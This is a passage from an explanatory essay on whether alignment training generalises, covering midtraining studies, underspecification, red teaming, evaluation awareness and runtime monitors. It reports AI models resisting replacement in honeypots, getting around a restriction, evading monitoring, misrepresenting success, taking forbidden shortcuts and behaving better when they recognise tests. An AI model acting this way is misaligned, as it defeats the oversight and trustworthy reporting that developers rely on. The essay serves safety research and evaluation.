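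In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied how such documents affect what a model learns from later examples. They trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a love of affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a love of American things. They then finetuned both copies on the same statements of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese over Brie. These statements fit either explanation, and each copy generalized according to its documents. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

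They then tested this on honeypots in which an email agent discovers that it may be replaced, although the later examples were all single-turn chats. With documents and examples together, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, examples that included step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. Neither the documents alone nor the examples alone came close to the combined result.

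This test of transfer is less demanding than it may seem, because Li and colleagues wrote the specification about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. The documents therefore covered the kind of decision in the evaluation, though the chats did not cover its setting. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, doesn't directly mention the honeypot scenarios. The advantage of the documents can also disappear with enough other training. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents.

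Li's team also compared ways of writing the specification. All versions had the same five rules. One added explanations, and another of equal length added more detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour, but explanations did more to reduce one failure, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules. Adding rules is the closest equivalent here to adding factors to vary, and it helped, but a list of rules gives no direct guidance on cases it omits.

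The main negative result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). A model similar to o4-mini was trained on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses a good action. A second copy was trained on scenarios with bad actions, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the scenarios, the copy with good examples scored best and the copy with bad examples worst. On more realistic chat tests, those two copies mostly scored about the same. On tests with tools, all three were statistically indistinguishable, so hundreds of millions of tokens about misbehaving AI did no measurable harm there.

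Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training can override documents a model has already trained on. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages. The documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules. The later training examples were ambiguous because the crew chosen under the charter was always also the cheapest. In tests where the two choices differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 later examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to choose a cheaper crew, that rate fell to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

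As with the moved coins in CoinRun, a few unambiguous examples outweighed all the data that was consistent with either goal. This helps a developer who knows which cases to include, but a few careless examples can also undo the effect of training on many documents.

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs | Ordinary chat | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
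| Li and colleagues | A specification about self-preservation and goals, with reasons | Chats that follow the specification | Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs choosing a good action | Reasoning, with no safety training | No significant difference on tests with tools |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter for dispatchers | Ambiguous examples, 2% of them replaced with conflicting ones | Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% |

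These results are compatible if documents mainly affect how a model interprets its later training. In Li's experiments, later chats demonstrated the behaviour that the documents had explained. OpenAI's later training was extensive and contained nothing for the documents to explain. The documents also differed: OpenAI's showed an AI choosing well in particular scenarios, while the other teams' also taught general principles. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so the cause of OpenAI's result remains uncertain. OpenAI also points out that 340 million tokens may have been too few, although Li's team used only 41 million.

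Documents look useful as an addition to good demonstrations, but much less useful as a substitute for them. Baines's team tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. When training included documents about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air still followed those two rules only 53% of the time (compared with 19% without the documents), and Gemma 3 27B followed them only 37% of the time (compared with 26%). Replacing the documents' worked examples of those rules with general descriptions reduced the gain.

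### Can anyone list the dimensions?

This advice to vary more assumes that developers know what varying means for text. A camera's position varies in familiar quantities such as height and angle, but a prompt is a sequence of thousands of words, and nobody knows how to define its dimensions or measure how far it is from another prompt. A developer could use the probability the model assigns to a prompt to measure how unfamiliar it is, but this is nearly circular, because it defines unfamiliar prompts as those that are unfamiliar to the model.

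Even if the dimensions were well defined, there would be too many to cover. Large language models commonly represent each token by several thousand numbers. With 8,192 numbers per token, two random directions are almost always within a degree or two of a right angle. If training varied 100 random directions, they would account on average for 100/8,192, or about 1.2%, of the squared length of a new random shift. Widening the ranges doesn't solve this problem, because extending 100 independent factors by 10% each at the same density of examples would take 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, times as much data.

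The health experiment is the best evidence that the effort can succeed despite these figures, which would make it hopeless if deployment moved prompts in random directions. Rewarding good behaviour in health conversations reduced cheating on programming tasks, even though health conversations cover a tiny part of the space of possible prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that behaviour relevant to alignment may be "relatively low-dimensional", so that a few shared tendencies shape behaviour in many different situations. The everyday sentences in Mai and Kaczér's experiment worked for a similar reason. They taught the model something about user situations in general, even though they didn't resemble the legal or medical cues.

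A direct check gives this idea only modest support. When Jagadeesh's team compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests, the average correlation between pairs of tests was just 0.11. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. The tests do seem to share something, but it doesn't explain most of the differences between models.

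Other results show that a model's behavior can depend on small details of its prompt. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on data that tends to make it claim to be Hitler when a question has a certain format. During training, a system prompt instructed the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, which was meant to explain the odd answers. After training, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but it often did when the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. A sensible list of contexts to vary would not have included either prompt.

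The dimensions that matter for alignment therefore depend partly on the training. A Python string or a word about roleplaying starts to affect a model's behaviour when the training data links it to a change in behaviour. Developers can't list every feature of a prompt, but they can search their own training data, which is much smaller than the space of all prompts, for features that always occur with one kind of answer, as the absence of tools did in Claude 4's safety training.

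Varying the context works less well when the training data can't distinguish between two behaviours. If graders reward honesty only where they can check the facts, a model that is always honest and a model that is honest only when someone can check will earn the same reward. Varying the topic, the tools and the system prompt doesn't change this. If the second model can recognise evaluations, it could also be honest during testing, so tests might not tell the two apart.

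## Testing for factors that nobody varied

Two models can behave alike in every test even when neither can recognise an evaluation. Developers usually test on examples set aside at random from the training data. For the factory arm, all of these examples come from a camera at 1.20 metres, so a policy that works out the camera's height from the edges of the table gives the same answers as a policy that assumes 1.20 metres, however many such images are tested.

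### Keeping a whole factor out of training

A developer can instead leave a factor out of training and then test on it. If the arm trains with varied lamps, friction and textures but a fixed camera, a test with the camera at 1.35 metres shows how well this kind of training prepares the arm for changes in a factor that was never varied. Fei's team ran such a test on the arm's starting pose, and Mintun used dissimilar corruptions to run the same kind of test on images.

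The drawback of holding out a factor is that a sensible developer would want the final model to train on it too. With six factors, the developer can train six models that each omit one, test each model on the factor it missed, and then train the final model on all six. The six scores evaluate the training method rather than the final model, and getting them takes six extra training runs.

A held-out factor also stops being a fair test once developers use its results to make decisions. Suppose ten training methods all have a true success rate of 60% when the camera is moved, and the developer gives each one 50 trials. By luck alone, the best of them will score about 71% on average. More trials would shrink this error, but tuning also makes the chosen method better at moved cameras in particular, for example by adding a wrist camera. The score is then weak evidence of how the method will handle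 a factor that nobody listed. Developers can limit the problem by tuning on some held-out factors and testing the others only once, at the end.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Training several copies of a model can reveal factors whose effects the training data doesn't determine. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on ImageNet-C images with the strongest corruptions, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

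| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Picking the copy that scored best on ordinary photographs would not have helped, because that score had no clear correlation with accuracy on corrupted ones. Pretraining a larger model on 300 million images did not remove the problem. The accuracy of thirty copies of that model varied by 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

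The same thing happened with a model that looks for diabetic eye disease. Ten copies varied more from one another on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera type does not easily explain the larger variation.

When copies of a model trained with different random seeds disagree about pixelated images, the training data probably did not determine how to handle them. A developer can search for other such factors by changing one candidate at a time and checking whether disagreement rises. This method compares the copies only with each other, so it also works on unlabeled pictures from a new site. Pairs of D'Amour's classifiers disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because every copy did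 about equally badly.

Disagreement between copies is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence of safety because every copy may have learned the same wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a new seed would not have made the classifier ignore it. Similarly, copies of the factory arm trained at one camera height would probably all miss a part 30 centimetres from the centre by the same 3.3 centimetres.

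### What twenty clean tests prove

Suppose a model passes tests on 20 held-out factors without a failure. Let p be the share of all such factors on which it would fail. If the developer drew the 20 independently, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14,

so with 95% confidence the model fails on at most about 14% of factors. A single failure among the 20 raises the limit to 22%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 factors without a failure. More trials per factor don't help with this, because a thousand trials with a moved camera still test only one factor.

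The calculation's weak point is its assumption that future factors come from the same population as the tested ones. Developers test factors that they have thought of and can easily change, and these are not a random sample of the factors that might vary in deployment. If 30% of future factors are of a kind that the tests could not have included, the model might fail on all of those, and the limit would rise from 14% to 0.7 × 14% + 30%, or about 40%.

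Conditions that caused trouble at earlier sites are probably the closest thing to a random sample of future surprises, as long as nobody has trained on them since. A developer with only one previous customer has very few such conditions to test.

### Automated search for failures

Deliberately searching for a system's failures is known as *red teaming*. On a robot this is slow, because somebody has to set up each condition by hand. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict the failures from edited photographs instead:

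1. The developer describes a change in words, such as a person standing close to the table.
2. An image-editing model makes this change in 100 photographs taken at the start of ordinary attempts, and a second model discards bad edits.
3. A program measures how far each edited picture lies from ordinary ones in the policy's internal representation, and flags those beyond a threshold.
4. The share of pictures without a flag is the predicted success rate.

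The policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary attempts, so the program sets the threshold to flag 35% of ordinary pictures. If it then flags 90% of the pictures with a raised table, the predicted success rate with a raised table is 10%.

Majumdar's team compared the predictions for two policies with the results of more than 500 real trials under twelve changes. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per change, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 10 points. The first policy's predictions were therefore about as accurate as the experiment could measure, but chance doesn't explain all of the second policy's error. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would hurt the first policy far more than having a person nearby would. The policy's actual success rate fell to about 10% with the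 new table height and hardly changed with the person there.

The team then collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions, which were blue light, a blue table and a different table height. Success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under other colours of light and table, but these changes are so similar to those in the new demonstrations that the result is weak evidence about unrelated factors.

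This search can test only changes that somebody describes and that show up in a picture, so it cannot find a weakness to heavier objects that look the same. The edits also leave shadows unchanged when the light changes. The twelve changes are of only five kinds: three colours of light, three colours of table, four added objects, a person and a different table height. Even a perfect score would still leave an upper limit of 22% on the failure rate if all twelve counted as independent draws, and 45% if they counted as five.

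To test a language model, developers can have another model invent situations, play the user and simulate the results of tool calls, while a judge model scores the transcripts for misbehaviour. Developers already rely on such automated audits when they release models. In June 2026, Anthropic cited one as evidence about Claude Fable 5, counting behaviours such as deception and helping users with misuse. The auditing model does not need a fixed list of factors, but it explores only situations that it is likely to write, with the tools and conversation length that developers allow. The judge scores only the kinds of misbehaviour named in its instructions.

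How long a model works alone turned out to be an important factor at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. A new model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying, and in one case it found a way around the restriction after an hour. The company's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, so it discovered the problem during limited internal use.

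Researchers can also look for failures in real use, where nobody has to choose the conditions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and of misrepresenting success in about 2%, though some sessions may have had both. This approach covers only conditions that have already occurred, and researchers still have to decide which behaviours to look for.

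### When being tested is a factor

Every scenario a developer builds is a test. A model's ability to recognise this is called *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, then being tested is a factor that stays fixed throughout evaluation and changes at deployment.

Current models recognise tests fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Asking directly probably overstates how often a model would consider the question unprompted.

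Model developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this method is becoming unreliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations much more often than Opus 4.5 but mentioned them less. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for how often this awareness affected a decision. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often two models took a forbidden shortcut in a honeypot, with and without a line in the prompt describing the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour.

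| Measurement | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% (Opus 4.5) | 45.5% (Opus 4.6) |
| Mentions being tested without being asked | 11.0% (Opus 4.5) | 2.3% (Opus 4.6) |
| Awareness shapes a choice in an audit | 32% (Opus 5) | 43% (Mythos 5.2) |
| Takes the shortcut, no added line | 57% (Fable 5.1) | 34% (Fable 5.2) |
| Takes the shortcut, with the line | 53% (Fable 5.1) | 7% (Fable 5.2) |

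The 43% figure comes from an automated judge that reads the model's internal activity. cheema points out that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The shortcut result is the most direct evidence of an effect, but it comes from one honeypot and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

Recognising a test does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI, and all six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. For example, a model that believes a test measures persistence might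 ignore a warning that it would respect in real work. The line in peralice's experiment may have had such a large effect because it mentioned agent behaviour, which revealed part of the objective.

Researchers can so far only partly detect a model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple linear classifiers could separate tests from other inputs in all six open models it examined. Donnelly's team tried the harder task of detecting whether a model had recognised a particular prompt as a test. They trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol. However, the model added it to 99.7% of questions from a standard exam and only 0.2% of honeypots like Anthropic's, so the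 experiment provides little evidence about awareness in the scenarios that matter most for safety.

### Should developers train on scenarios that look like tests?

Some decisions, such as whether to accept being replaced, almost never come up in ordinary data, so developers who want to train a model on them have to construct scenarios. Leaving such scenarios out of training would not prevent evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that during OpenAI's capability training of o3, which included no alignment scenarios, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model explicitly mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

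Training on constructed scenarios may teach a model to recognise their style and behave well only there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on synthetic honeypots, is a worrying example. The rate at which it remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to the system card that Li and colleagues cite, and it behaved worse than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Nobody has shown that the honeypots caused either result, but they were no longer a fair test once the model had trained on them. Training on constructed scenarios still seems worthwhile if developers vary the scenarios' style and keep whole families of them for testing only.

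Developers can also make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the new model write its own. But Li's team found that even after up to nine messages were replaced, the model that had produced the original conversation still influenced how test-like it seemed. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing descriptions of specific evaluations from pretraining data. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, suggest making real use look more like a test, so that a model could never be sure it was unobserved. Both ideas still need experiments.

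Developers can already vary test cues like any other factor by running the same scenario with and without them. If behaviour changes, as it did for Fable 5.2, the ordinary test score is a poor guide to behaviour in deployment. If it stays the same, the model may still be responding to cues that were present in both runs.

### Detecting trouble during use

When testing misses a factor, a system can still check for unfamiliar inputs while it runs, but unfamiliar conditions do not always cause failure. In one simulated task in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), a robot succeeded in 89% of familiar attempts and 57% of unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would stop the 57% of unfamiliar attempts that would have succeeded and miss the 11% of familiar attempts that fail. The detector in Majumdar and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem.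 On real pictures from the twelve changed conditions, its predicted success rates were off by an average of 20 percentage points for one policy and 21 for the other.

Detectors also need examples of normal operation, and the failure-prediction experiments used only 10 to 50 runs per task to set them up. If a developer sets the alarm at the highest score among 10 normal runs, the next normal run has about a 1 in 11 chance of setting it off, compared with about 1 in 51 if the developer uses 50 runs. A detector that relies on the policy's own representation can also miss changes that the representation doesn't capture, so it might score the factory's pictures as normal even though every part is slightly smaller.

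Once an alarm goes off, the system can stop or hand over to a person. The model then doesn't have to guess how to handle a kind of change it never saw in training, but somebody must be able to take over in time. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reads the whole sequence of actions, pauses the session and lets the user decide whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low severity. OpenAI gives no overall detection rate. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

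False alarms matter because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 2% of sessions contain it, and a monitor stops 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 sessions, it will stop 18 correctly and 49 wrongly. Users who find that almost three out of four alarms are false may start approving stopped sessions without looking.

Developers can also add the conditions of each incident to training. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, trained them to do better, and reports that the resulting model stayed aligned for longer. Improvement on evaluations built from incidents also carried over to safer behaviour in use. But developers can do this only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers keep building evaluations from the misbehaviour they catch and training against it, they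 may select for models that misbehave only where nobody is watching.
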